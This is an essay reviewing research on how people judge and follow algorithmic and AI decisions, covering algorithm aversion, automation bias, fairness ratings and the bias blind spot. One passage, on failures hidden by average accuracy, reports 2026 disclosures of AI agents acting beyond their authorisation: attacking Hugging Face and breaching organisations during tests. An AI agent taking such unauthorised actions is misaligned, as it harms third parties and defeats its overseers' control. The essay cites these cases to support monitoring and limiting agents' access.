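*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of this last idea, with Americans and Canadians recruited online. In most of them, participants read about a decision that put someone's life or liberty at risk. One group read that a human had made the decision, and another that a computer had. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to decide. Five of these studies had about 240 participants each, and the drone-strike study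 that varied the outcome had 485.

| Decision | Human | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| A drone strike, with the good and bad outcomes combined | 3.53 | 1.90 |

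People preferred the human even when the computer's decision turned out well, so they were not simply assuming that the computer would choose badly. Participants also rated how capable each decision-maker was of thinking and feeling. In the parole study, the computer scored 2.73 out of 5 for thinking and planning, and the human committee scored 3.88. For feeling, the computer scored 1.20 and the committee 3.70. These ratings statistically accounted for part of the difference in acceptability.

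That does not prove that the computer's lack of feeling caused the aversion. In another study, the researchers gave a computer an expressive voice and had it say it could feel emotions. Participants rated its capacity for feeling somewhat higher but found it hardly more acceptable as a decision-maker. Its average acceptability rating was 2.43, against 2.29 for a computer with a flat voice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

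The aversion also weakened when people could compare performance directly. When a doctor and a computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer to decide about the surgery. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer and 28% stayed with the doctor. In a separate version, each participant saw just one decision-maker, along with the average success rate for doctors. The computer's higher success rate then made no significant difference to how acceptable participants found it. People may therefore object to a machine in the abstract and still choose it when they see that a human would fail more often.

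Even if only a being with feelings can bear moral responsibility, the responsible person does not have to make each decision. A parole board could answer for its choice of program, the rules it set and the results. When Bigman and Gray offered 100 people three ways to make the surgery decision, 64 chose a doctor advised by a computer, 32 chose a doctor alone and 4 chose the computer alone. None of the options had the computer decide and a named doctor answer for the decision, so the result doesn't show whether people would accept that.

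AI systems can also give reasons for their decisions. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, asked 150 Americans to choose among three imaginary AI systems that were equally accurate. One could not explain its decisions, one gave truthful explanations that seemed foreign to human thinking, and one gave truthful explanations and reasoned like a thoughtful person. A clear majority preferred the third system in 5 of 16 areas, including decisions about bail and military targeting. For self-driving cars and kidney allocation, more than half of the participants rated truthful explanations as essential or very desirable.

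This suggests that when people demand reasons, they largely want an honest explanation, whether a human or an AI makes the decision. Current AI systems may not be able to give one. Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that a language model's written reasoning often differs from the process that produced its answer. People may not report their own reasons any more accurately, but an official can at least be cross-examined and punished for lying.

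An explanation is of little use if nobody can act on it. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) mentions a lawsuit by teachers in Houston, whose school district used an algorithm's scores to evaluate them and end their contracts. The teachers needed to know what the scores were based on and to have someone with the authority to withdraw a score, so a head teacher who merely read it out would not have helped them.

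### Being heard

People care about how an authority treats them as well as what it decides. Psychologists who study procedural justice find that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily if the authority was neutral, showed them respect and let them give their side. One explanation is that this treatment convinces them that the authority is at least trying to do the right thing. Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial fairness?*, suggest that people can more easily attribute good motives to a person than to an algorithm. Respect may also show people that they count as members of the community, and they may feel like data points instead if a program handles their case.

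If this is right, people should generally rate human decisions as fairer, but the evidence is mixed. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked 1,598 Americans to rate the fairness of procedures for deploying police, admitting pupils to a school and placing refugees in towns. Each participant read about a single way of combining human and algorithm, used in all three settings. Ratings ran from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

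| Who decides | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| A human who sees the algorithm's assessment and always makes their own | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| A human who usually just follows the algorithm | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| An algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

People rated the algorithm alone as the least fair option in every setting, but its average rating was only a quarter of a point below the human's, and in policing the two were practically equal. They also rated a human who usually follows the algorithm about as fair as a human working alone. Participants expected the human and the algorithm to be about equally accurate, and the preference for the human remained after Hermstrüwer and Langenbach took expected accuracy into account. So the preference does not seem to come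 only from a belief that algorithms make more mistakes.

The study provides little evidence about the value of a hearing. The procedures differed in who assessed the facts, but officials gathered those facts in the same way. Neither the algorithm nor a human who studied the file alone listened to anyone.

Hobson and colleagues found a similarly uneven pattern among 642 people in the UK. Participants read about police officers who used either their own judgement or an algorithm to decide whom to stop and search or where to send patrols. People trusted the decision about patrols much less when it came from an algorithm, but the source made no difference to their trust in the decision to search. According to the study's abstract, people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair, but the results show no significant overall difference in fairness. People rated decisions as fairer when the search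 found something or the patrols cut crime, whichever method the officer had used, so they may partly judge a procedure by its outcome.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also review earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, people thought a human judge fairer than an algorithmic one. Another, with 600 participants, found no difference between bail decisions that a judge made with and without a computer program. In a third, students rated university admissions by an algorithm as fairer than those by a committee. In a study of traffic enforcement, Black participants preferred cameras to police officers after seeing a picture that suggested few of the officers were Black. People who expect a human decision-maker to be prejudiced against them have little reason to expect fair treatment from one.

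People can also rate a human decision-maker as fairer than the decisions warrant. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy Than Identical Human Assessments*, showed participants assessments of whether loan applicants would repay, attributing identical assessments to either a statistical model or a human analyst. Some sets of assessments were biased against women. Participants rated the model as less accurate and less fair than the analyst, and judged a biased analyst about as favourably as an unbiased model. A bank that went by customers' impressions might therefore keep a process that discriminates against some of them.

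Of the four reasons, the wish to be heard comes closest to requiring a human decision-maker, because a hearing is only a courtesy if the listener cannot change the result. Even so, a program could make a provisional decision and an official could hear the applicant before it became final. Many people would probably skip the hearing for a parking fine but insist on one before losing custody of a child. A right to a hearing on request would allow for both preferences.

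### Failures that average accuracy hides

An accuracy figure does not show whether mistakes fall on the same people. Suppose loan officers at three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. All three will refuse only 1 good applicant in 1,000. If the banks instead share a program with the same error rate, all three will refuse the same 100 in 1,000. A program can also affect a whole country at once. In 2020, an algorithm calculated A-level exam results in England and lowered almost 40% of them, and after an outcry its results were replaced by teachers' predicted marks, as Hobson and colleagues recount. An accuracy figure also does not show what an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, might do beyond its task. In 2026, developers disclosed several cases of agents acting outside their authorisation. OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging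 Face Incident Technical Report* that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

These failures justify having people who monitor a system and can stop it, but having a human decide every case is a poor safeguard against most of them. Someone who compares results across schools can see that the algorithm has lowered thousands of grades, while an examiner checking one pupil's grade cannot. Human errors are not always independent either, since loan officers who share a prejudice will refuse the same applicants. Banks could get some of the benefit of independence by using different programs. The agents did things nobody had authorised, and limiting their access and requiring human approval before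 risky actions address that more directly than a right to have a human decide one's case.

### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

Some laws already give people a right to human review of certain automated decisions. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked in 2020 whether there is a good justification for a general right to a human decision by the government. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* still considers his analysis the most significant and systematic one available, although AI has changed dramatically since he published it. Huq considers four possible grounds for the right:

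- Human decisions might be more accurate across the whole population.
- People have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and in receiving reasons.
- A machine's decision might be insufficiently reasoned or insufficiently tailored to the individual.
- Machine decisions might harm people other than those whose cases they settle.

Huq concludes that none of these justifies a general right. The evidence for algorithms' accuracy weakens the first ground. Agencies can often meet the second by offering hearings and explanations while still using an algorithm. The third applies to many human decisions too, since officials also sort people into categories such as "first-time offender". The last ground might include a loss of public cooperation with the law, which procedural justice researchers fear will follow if people come to see legal decisions as unfair. But people's ratings of imaginary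 cases do not show that they would obey the law less.

Huq rejects a general right to a human decision, but he would still limit what the government may automate according to what predictive tools can technically do. Where such tools are suitable, he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. A benefits claimant would be entitled to a sound program, but not guaranteed a correct result.

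Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* defends a right of this kind but warns that individual appeals can make decisions less accurate. Suppose a program correctly gives some pupils low grades, and mostly wealthy parents appeal. If the people who hear the appeals are easily persuaded, they will raise correct grades and increase the total number of errors. The essay therefore recommends reviewing how well the program performs overall and whether it can improve.

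Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision would protect claimants as a group better than it protects any one of them. If a program wrongly refuses 5 claimants in 100 and no available alternative does better, those five have had a well-calibrated decision, and the right gives them no remedy. An official who heard their appeals might discover the mistake or decide that the rule should not apply to them. Whether appeals reduce errors overall depends on how often officials correct the program's mistakes and how often they add their own. Solove and Matsumi have doubts about automated decisions, but they concede that humans often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output.

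## The case that the greater danger is too much trust in AI

Some researchers think the greater danger is that reviewers will approve an algorithm's output without noticing its mistakes, because organisations often justify using AI by promising that a person will check it. Rigissa Megalokonomou, an economist who has tested how well teachers catch an AI's errors, told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the standard reassurance is "don't worry, a human will check its work". If reviewers mostly accept what they see, the mistakes get through and the organisation wrongly believes it has a working safeguard.

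This view is compatible with the evidence that people prefer a human, since much of that evidence comes from people who stated their preference without having seen an AI's answer.

### When following a machine is a mistake

Guo and colleagues pointed out that a loan officer does best to follow a generally accurate program if her files give no clue to its mistakes. Automation bias requires such a clue. Suppose the program recommends a loan to a man whose employer is about to close, and his file contains the closure notice. An officer who approves the loan anyway shows automation bias, because the file exposed the program's mistake. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* explains that in medicine, accepting a machine's diagnosis despite evidence that conflicts with it is known as a commission error.

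To demonstrate automation bias, an experiment has to give people evidence against a machine's advice that is strong enough to outweigh the machine's track record. It is hard to check whether the evidence is strong enough when participants have to guess the track record. To show that people follow the advice because it comes from a machine, the experiment also needs a second group who get the same advice from a person, since people follow wrong advice from colleagues too.

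### Algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported six experiments on how people treat advice from an algorithm. In five of them, participants made an estimate, saw advice and could then revise it. Everyone doing the same task got the same advice, but some read that it came from other people and some that it came from an algorithm. The table covers the four of these experiments that did not include experts. In the first three, both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged many people's estimates.

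| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from people | Weight on advice from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecast songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict whom a stranger would find attractive | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess the weight again, with one other person as the human adviser | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction task, the researchers, on average, wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice. In the repeat of the weight task, another 52 people could choose their adviser, and 75% chose the algorithm.

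The effect shrank when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Using the airline-passenger task from Dietvorst and colleagues, Logg and colleagues asked 403 people whose forecast should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Nobody had seen the algorithm make a mistake, which helps explain why Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had watched it err.

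The effect also disappeared among experts. Logg and colleagues gave 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public the same four questions, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The public gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

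These results don't show that people trust algorithms too much, because the advice was mostly good and participants would usually have done better to follow it more closely. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's advice from the estimates of 314 people. Logg and colleagues calculated that the best weights were 0.5 for the single person and 1 for the algorithm. Participants gave them 0.24 and 0.34, so they favoured the algorithm but underweighted its advice by more than they underweighted the person's. The worry is that the word "algorithm" will also make bad advice more persuasive.

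### Teachers and harsh marks

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this worry on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the others that an AI had. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. In one version four were correct, so the student deserved 8 and the mark was too harsh. In the other only one was correct, so the student deserved 2 and the mark was too generous. The teachers then gave their own mark.

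When the suggested mark was too harsh, the teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.39 points if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.59 if it came from the AI, a difference of about 14%. Adjusting for the teachers' subject, region, experience and other characteristics raises the difference to 0.30 points, which gives the study's headline figure of 22%. When the suggested mark was too generous, the average errors were about 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for the AI, a difference that chance could easily produce. However, the AI label could have reduced the error by as much as 0.6 points or increased it by as much as 0.4, so the experiment does not rule out the same deference to generous marks.

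The harsh marks come close to a clean demonstration of automation bias, because the checklist contradicted them and the study also tested marks attributed to a colleague. But little of the error depended on the AI. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been off by 3 points. Teachers were off by nearly half that when the mark came from a colleague, and the AI label added only 0.2 to 0.3 points. No group graded the exercise without a suggested mark, so some teachers may have just disagreed with the checklist's scoring.

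The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they don't suggest that familiarity with technology makes someone a better reviewer.

It is unclear why the teachers deferred. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to a belief that the AI was capable and responsible. But after they had finished marking, the teachers rated the AI as less capable than a colleague, even when its mark was harsh. If seeing a grader as capable makes teachers defer to it, lower ratings should have made them defer to the AI less.

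### Doctors and patients who contradict the AI

A doctor can sometimes discover that an AI is wrong by watching what happens to her patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with 223 physicians recruited online, that tested whether doctors do this. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the rest as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

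The classification was worthless because patients in the two groups recovered at the same rates. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate with the drug | 70% | 70% |
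| Recovery rate without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, following the AI meant withholding a drug from many people who would have benefited from it, and in the second it meant giving a useless drug to more people.

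The patients' recoveries were fairly strong evidence against the AI. A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 17 "less sensitive" patients and saw about 12 recover. Suppose she took the label to mean that only 40% of them would recover with the drug. Seeing 12 recover is about 26 times more likely if the true rate is 70% than if it is 40%, so she would need a great deal of confidence in the AI to dismiss that evidence.

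The physicians might have had some reason to trust the AI, since they knew nothing about the disease and their training teaches them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI may have been sensible, and that their experiments cannot fully separate this from bias. But they argue that the physicians' ratings of the drug should still have reflected the recoveries the physicians had seen.

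The AI was not responsible for all of the error. Physicians in the second experiment gave a useless drug an average rating of 47 even for patients whom the AI had classed as less sensitive. People often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway. The labels explain the gap of about 20 points between the ratings for the two groups of patients, but neither experiment tested whether labels from a human specialist would have produced the same gap. An earlier study by Vinas and colleagues found much the same pattern among members of the public without attributing the classification to an AI.

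### People who stop saying "I don't know"

The largest effects come from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked difficult questions and could always decline to answer. According to IBM's news site, IBM Think, the questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

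In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, people working alone answered correctly 27.5% of the time, compared with 9.2% for people with access to the AI. Confidence nearly doubled with access to the AI, according to the preprint's abstract, while The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a larger rise, from 30% to 76%.

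Participants still became much less willing to admit that they didn't know when the AI's answer appeared automatically rather than on request. When they earned money for correct answers and lost it for wrong ones, they followed the AI less and were more accurate, so some of the reliance was probably carelessness. Even with these incentives, they declined to answer much less often than people without the AI.

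Much of this behaviour may not count as automation bias. Most people remembered the film only vaguely, and someone who can't remember the colour of a uniform may reasonably consult a system that usually gets such things right. The fall in correct answers is more worrying, because it suggests that the AI led some people away from correct answers they would otherwise have given. People also had a reason to admit doubt, since they lost nothing by declining to answer and could lose money by answering wrongly.

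Valerio Capraro told IBM Think that this looked like people outsourcing their judgement, whereas earlier research found that people move only part of the way toward a human adviser's opinion. The comparison is not quite fair, because someone estimating a weight can move 30% of the way toward the advice, while someone naming a colour has to accept or reject the AI's answer.

### Disliking AI and following it anyway

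Researchers at City St George's, University of London, tested whether people who distrust AI resist its advice on investment decisions. Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей* ("Dislike of artificial intelligence does not reduce its influence on people"), a Ukrainian news report, describes a series of experiments with more than 1,250 participants. Most said at the start that they would rather get advice from a human than from an AI. Participants then made an investment decision, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change their decision, with real money to win or lose.

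The researchers found no difference in how much the two kinds of adviser influenced people's decisions. They suggest that liking an adviser and learning from one have different causes, just as someone may prefer watching videos but learn more from reading. A person who tells an interviewer that she dislikes AI may therefore still be influenced by its advice. The result does not show that people were influenced too much, because that depends on how good the advice was.

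Other experiments fit this pattern. The Greek teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let an AI grade and doubted that it was ethical, yet they let its harsh marks stand more than a colleague's. In the first drug experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict how often they gave the drug, and neither did their ratings of this AI's reliability. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies. As Hedrih (2026) recounts in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and they were just as persuasive when labelled as an AI's work as when labelled as a human expert's. Most participants believed the labels.

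Dislike of AI can still protect people if it keeps them from asking AI for advice. The investment experiments removed that option by assigning participants an adviser. Outside the laboratory, avoiding AI advice is also getting harder, because search engines and workplace software display AI answers that users did not request. According to Ракурс, the London researchers note that young people dislike AI more than older people do but also use it more.

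### Influence that people do not notice

People may also fail to notice that an AI has changed their judgement. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 120 people to estimate the percentage of dots on a screen that were moving to the right. Participants worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made equally large errors in both directions. On each trial, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's, so they could not copy it.

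After working with the biased algorithm, people's own estimates shifted about 2 points to the right. After working with the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Glickman and Sharot calculated that these two influences were equally strong, relative to how much people's estimates normally varied, but participants reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them much more.

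A shift of 2 points is small for an algorithm that was wrong by 25. But in a follow-up experiment, people worked longer, and with only the biased algorithm, and their bias rose to 5 points and was still growing. A loan officer who uses the same program every day might slowly adopt its mistakes, even if she makes up her mind before looking at its recommendation.

In another of their experiments, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw another answer and could change their own. When the two answers differed, participants switched 33% of the time if the other answer came from an AI and 11% of the time if it came from a person. Most of this difference came from whether the answer was labelled as AI or human. People switched 32% of the time when human answers were labelled as AI, and 17% when AI answers were labelled as human. Over time, people who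 worked with an AI that rated faces as sad too often became more likely to rate them as sad.

Glickman and Sharot point out that it is rational for people to learn from an AI they think is better than they are, even though they will learn its biases too. People who learn readily from an AI will improve if it is accurate and get worse if it is not. Making them resist its influence altogether would prevent both effects.

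### People who reject good advice

Other experiments have found that people in the same situation, with an AI's answer in front of them, trust it too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether statements about car accidents, surgery and missed deadlines were true. Participants saw a fictitious lie-detecting AI's judgement on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and gave their own on the same scale. Some were told that the AI was 54% accurate, and others 89%.

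Participants with the 89% model moved its answer an average of 17 points toward "true" when it judged a statement a lie, but only about 3 points toward "lie" when it judged a statement true. These changes made their ratings less accurate than the model's own. Given a true statement and a false one, participants would have rated the true one as more truthful about 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the model alone.

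The finding in the title, that people rejected confident accusations most, needs some caution. Someone who ignored the AI and always answered 0 would be 45 points from an accusation at −45 but only 5 points from one at −5, so the distance would grow with the AI's confidence anyway. However, when the AI judged statements true, people's answers did not move further from the AI's as its confidence grew. This suggests a real reluctance to accuse people of lying. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and that a false accusation has harmful social consequences. Participants also overrated themselves. On average, those with the 89% model thought they were slightly better than the model, although people generally detect lies at about the rate of chance.

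Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence. If both rest on the same shadow in an X-ray, a doctor who does this counts the shadow twice.

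In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people checked facts online with the help of AI predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement, but they also put less effort into checking when the AI was confident. Someone who does both may underuse accurate predictions and still be less able to catch the AI's errors.

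### Why the results point both ways

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers design their experiments. Suppose that when a loan officer disagrees with the program, she follows it half the time, at random. If the program is always wrong in an experiment, researchers will find that she accepts half of its bad advice and conclude that she trusts it too much. If it is always right, they will find that she rejects half of its good advice and conclude that she trusts it too little, even though she behaved the same way in both experiments.

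Researchers also judge trust in AI by different standards. Goulas and colleagues compared trust in an AI with trust in a colleague, while Loconte and colleagues compared people's judgements with what the AI would have achieved alone. People can give an AI more weight than a human and still give it too little, as they did when Logg and colleagues offered them the combined estimate of 314 people.

People also seem more likely to follow an AI when they have no firm opinion, as with an invented disease or a forgotten detail in a film, and more likely to resist it when they think they can judge for themselves, whether or not they can. This pattern fits the lie-detection experiment, the radiologists, the national security professionals and the drop from 88% to 66% when people could bet on their own forecasts. The teachers fit it less well, since they were experts with a checklist and still left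 some of the error in place, although they corrected a good part of it. Reluctance to harm someone explains less than it first appears to, because an undeserved low mark also harms a student, and teachers were more willing to let one stand when it came from an AI.

### How often people are misled in ordinary use

In the experiments with teachers, physicians and film questions, the researchers deliberately used wrong advice. This is a good way to find out what people do when an AI fails, but it cannot show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because that also depends on how often the AI is wrong.

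On the film questions, people working alone were right 27.5% of the time, and people given advice that was almost always wrong were right 9.2% of the time. If people using the AI were right 90% of the time when its advice was correct, they would get more answers right than people working alone as long as the AI was right on more than about 23% of the questions. Current AI systems probably do much better than that on most everyday questions. But this calculation counts only correct answers. A patient asking whether two medicines are safe together may prefer an honest "I don't know" to a confident mistake, and would want the AI to be far more reliable before trusting its advice.

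Warning people to be sceptical of AI may not protect them from trusting it too much. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tested such warnings in two image-classification experiments in which the AI's advice got worse over time. According to their research group, TRR 318 at Paderborn University, the warnings did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it. A general warning doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong, so they may reject good advice along with the bad.

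## How well people judge their own impartiality

A loan officer who overrules the bank's program because she thinks it is biased assumes that her own judgement is less biased. She may be right, but people are poor at judging their own bias. Most think they are less prone to bias than other people, a tendency called the bias blind spot. According to the review *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance*, it begins in childhood, appears across cultures, and affects decisions in investing, medicine, human resources and law.

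The bias blind spot, people's tendency to see themselves as less biased than others, could help explain algorithm aversion if it makes human decisions look fairer than they are. But many people who prefer a human decision-maker want someone else to decide, such as a judge or a doctor, and a belief about their own impartiality may not explain that preference.

### The first experiments

In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross began by describing eight biases to 24 Stanford students, including the tendency to take credit for success but blame failure on circumstances. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each bias on a scale of 1 to 9, giving themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

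Stanford students might be less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 other students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller this time, with students rating their own bias at 5.05 on average and their classmates' at 5.85. A class cannot be less biased than its own average member, so the two figures should have been about equal if everyone had judged correctly. The students may have underestimated their own bias or overestimated their classmates', and the survey can't show which.

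The students did, however, think they were at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take (the planning fallacy). People usually find out about these weaknesses, for example when they miss a deadline, but nothing alerts them when they assume that a good-looking classmate is also clever.

In a survey at San Francisco airport, 76 travellers compared themselves with other travellers on 16 biases. Six raters separately judged how aware people are of each bias when it affects them. The travellers thought they were less prone than others to the biases that the raters said people seldom notice, by about half a point on a nine-point scale. They did not think they were less prone to the biases that people do notice.

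The biases that people seldom notice were mostly also the embarrassing ones, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The travellers' claims were more closely related to how embarrassing a bias was (a correlation of 0.70) than to how hard it was to notice (0.42), so vanity may matter at least as much as lack of awareness. Pronin and colleagues think the two work together, because people try to get rid of the embarrassing biases they notice and tend to be left with those they haven't noticed.

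In another study, 91 students compared themselves with the average Stanford student on six traits, including dependability and selfishness. Overall, 79 of them rated themselves as better than average. The researchers then explained that 70% to 80% of people do this and asked the students how accurate their ratings had been. Of the 79, only 24% said they had rated themselves too favourably, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest.

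Some of these students were surely right, but if the 91 were typical of Stanford, only about 45 could belong in the better half of students. At least 34 of the 79 had therefore overrated themselves, though only 19 admitted it.

The last study used 20 pairs of strangers, who took a fake test of social intelligence. The researchers told one member of each pair, chosen at random, that she had done well and the other that she had done badly. In 15 of the pairs, the person with the good score thought the test was more valid than her partner did. People in these pairs then rated, from 1 to 7, how much their own score had influenced their opinion of the test and how much their partner's score had influenced hers. On average, they gave themselves 3.57 and their partners 4.30.

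Nearly all of the difference came from people with good scores, who rated their partners 5.00 and themselves 3.67. Those with bad scores gave ratings of 3.60 and 3.40. It may be easier to see bias in someone who complains about a test she failed than in someone who praises a test she passed. The comparison included only 30 people, so the evidence is weak, but it concerns a bias that both partners had just shown, whereas people in the surveys answered questions about their general habits.

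### Looking inward for bias

Pronin's main explanation is that people judge themselves and others on different evidence. Suppose the loan officer wonders whether she treats women unfairly. She remembers thinking about each applicant's income and debts but not about anyone's sex, so she concludes that she was fair. A colleague doesn't know what she was thinking, but he can see that she refused more women than men with the same income. Her memory may be accurate, because a bias can make an applicant seem risky without her ever thinking about the applicant's sex.

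*Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (Pronin and Kugler, 2007) found that people looking for bias in themselves gave more weight to their thoughts than to their behaviour, but did not do this when judging others. Pronin (2007) adds that people are convinced they see the world as it is. When two people disagree, each tends to conclude that the other is biased. A loan officer who disagrees with a program may therefore treat the disagreement as evidence against the program.

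In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) question how much introspection explains the blind spot, which is people's tendency to see themselves as less biased than others. They ran two experiments with a total of 1,057 Americans and Canadians, found a blind spot for every bias they asked about, and compared three explanations for it. In the first experiment, participants rated their own susceptibility to bias at 4.20 out of 7 on average, and the average participant's at 4.73.

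The size of a person's blind spot for a particular bias generally did not predict how strongly they showed that bias in a test. Of the six biases tested, the only exception was the halo effect, in which one good quality makes a person's other qualities look better. Participants who did better on a reasoning test claimed to be less biased than others by a slightly larger margin, with a correlation of 0.20 in both experiments.

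The explanation from introspection did only a little better, with participants' reliance on introspection accounting for about 1% of the variation in the blind spot. Even when rating themselves, participants said they had relied more on how people generally behave than on searching their own thoughts. However, this test and the one by Pronin and Kugler both depend on people's reports of how they reached a judgement, and people use introspection to produce those reports.

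Mandel and colleagues found most support for a simpler explanation. Researchers usually tell participants that people in general show a bias, then ask how much the average person shows it. A sensible participant will repeat what she has just read. The statement is much weaker evidence about herself, so she can rate herself lower without any error in reasoning. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale, while 50% rated themselves above it. If this explanation is complete, the blind spot is largely a product of questionnaires and should do little harm outside them.

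That is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain some of the earlier results. The Stanford students read about the planning fallacy in the same survey and did not exempt themselves from it. In the fake-test experiment, people judged a particular partner whose score and opinion they could see, so they had no need to repeat a general statement about people.

### The same ratings, with and without an algorithm's name on them

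A better test would hold the decisions constant and change only who seems to have made them. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) did this in some of the nine experiments in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*. Participants rated how likely they would be to rent Airbnb listings, or rated ride-hailing drivers on qualities such as driving skill and trustworthiness. They had useful information, including star ratings and the number of trips a driver had made. They also saw a photograph that showed the driver's age, gender and attractiveness, or a name that suggested the host was white or Black, neither of which should have affected their ratings.

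The researchers then showed each participant a summary of either the participant's own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on them. Sometimes the algorithm was real, and sometimes the researchers showed participants their own ratings and falsely said that an algorithm had produced them. As Morewedge explains in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, the researchers next told participants about a bias that might have affected the ratings, such as guests being less likely to rent from hosts with distinctively African American names. Participants then judged how much the bias had affected the ratings.

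Participants saw more bias in ratings they thought an algorithm had made than in ratings presented as their own. This held for race, gender, age and attractiveness, even among participants who belonged to the disadvantaged group, such as women or Black people. When the algorithm was fictitious, the two sets of ratings were identical, so the ratings themselves could not explain the difference.

Some participants might have seen the bias in their own ratings but been too embarrassed to say so. To discourage this, the researchers offered a cash bonus to participants whose judgement of the bias matched another participant's judgement of the same ratings. To win it, people had to consider how their ratings would look to someone else. They still reported less bias in their own ratings than in the algorithm's, so embarrassment is unlikely to be the main cause.

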